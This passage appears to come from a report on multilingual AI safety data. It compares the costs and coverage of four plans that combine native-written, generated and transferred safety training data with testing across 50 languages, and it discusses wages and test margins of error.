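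| Plan | Native writing | Mixed | Generated | Transfer with testing | Neither data nor tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native data first | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 25 | $250,000 |
| Three tiers | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 0 | $233,000 |
| Generated data everywhere | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | $61,500 |
| Native seeds everywhere | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $241,000 |

Putting native data first leaves half of the languages untested. The model might be safe in many of them, but the developer wouldn't know which. Training on MSafeTemp did also lower ASR in languages outside the corpus. Dropping one of the six native datasets would free enough money for generated data in 20 languages and tests in all 50, so the three-tier plan is clearly better unless the sixth language has an exceptional need.

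The three-tier plan leaves 45 languages without any native-written examples. Of these, 25 have no safety training data, and the model may refuse correctly but in English, as the smaller RefusEU model often did. In the other 20, coverage of local harms depends on the model that generates the data, which may have little information about them. A native speaker who checks 300 pairs can find faulty examples but may not notice that a whole subject is missing.

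Generating training examples for every language costs about a quarter as much, but none of the examples come from native writers. Earlier experiments showed diminishing returns, so most of the money left over would be hard to spend usefully on more generated pairs.

Native seeds in every language would give each language some examples of local harms. But 300 pairs spread over the nine harm categories that Aakanksha and colleagues used would give only about 33 per category, too few to cover differences between regions, religions or political groups. The generated variants would vary the wording without adding new situations. For languages where disputes over law or religion make many answers difficult, the developer might still need the thousands of examples that the three-tier plan provides for five languages.

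The two plans need nearly the same amount of native speakers' time, about 7,000 hours for three tiers and 7,250 for seeds everywhere. The three-tier plan concentrates most of this work in five languages, while seeds everywhere requires writers in all 50. Even transfer with testing requires 15 hours from a qualified reader in each language. A developer who pays readers should find more of them than Neuwinger and colleagues found as volunteers, but would probably still find nobody suitable for some languages. Only generated data would be available for those languages, and the developer should report them as unchecked.

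None of the four plans adequately tests local harms, because the $480 pays native speakers to read test prompts rather than write them. If writing a prompt takes ten minutes, 50 prompts about local harms would cost $250 per language, or $12,500 in all. The three-tier plan could afford this with the roughly $17,000 it has left. With 50 prompts and a measured ASR of 10%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the test would reveal only serious weaknesses.

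The developer also doesn't have to assign languages to tiers in advance. Testing the English-trained model in every language costs at most $24,000, including the repeat test after further training. If the model proved unsafe in 15 languages, 3,000 generated pairs for each would cost another $5,250. The developer could then reserve native writing for languages where those pairs didn't help or where the remaining failures involved local matters.

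Wages affect these plans much more than the price of computation does. The three-tier plan would cost about $93,000 at $10 an hour and about $443,000 at $60 an hour. At $60 an hour, a developer with the original $250,000 could pay for full native writing in only two languages while still keeping generated data in 20 and tests in the rest.
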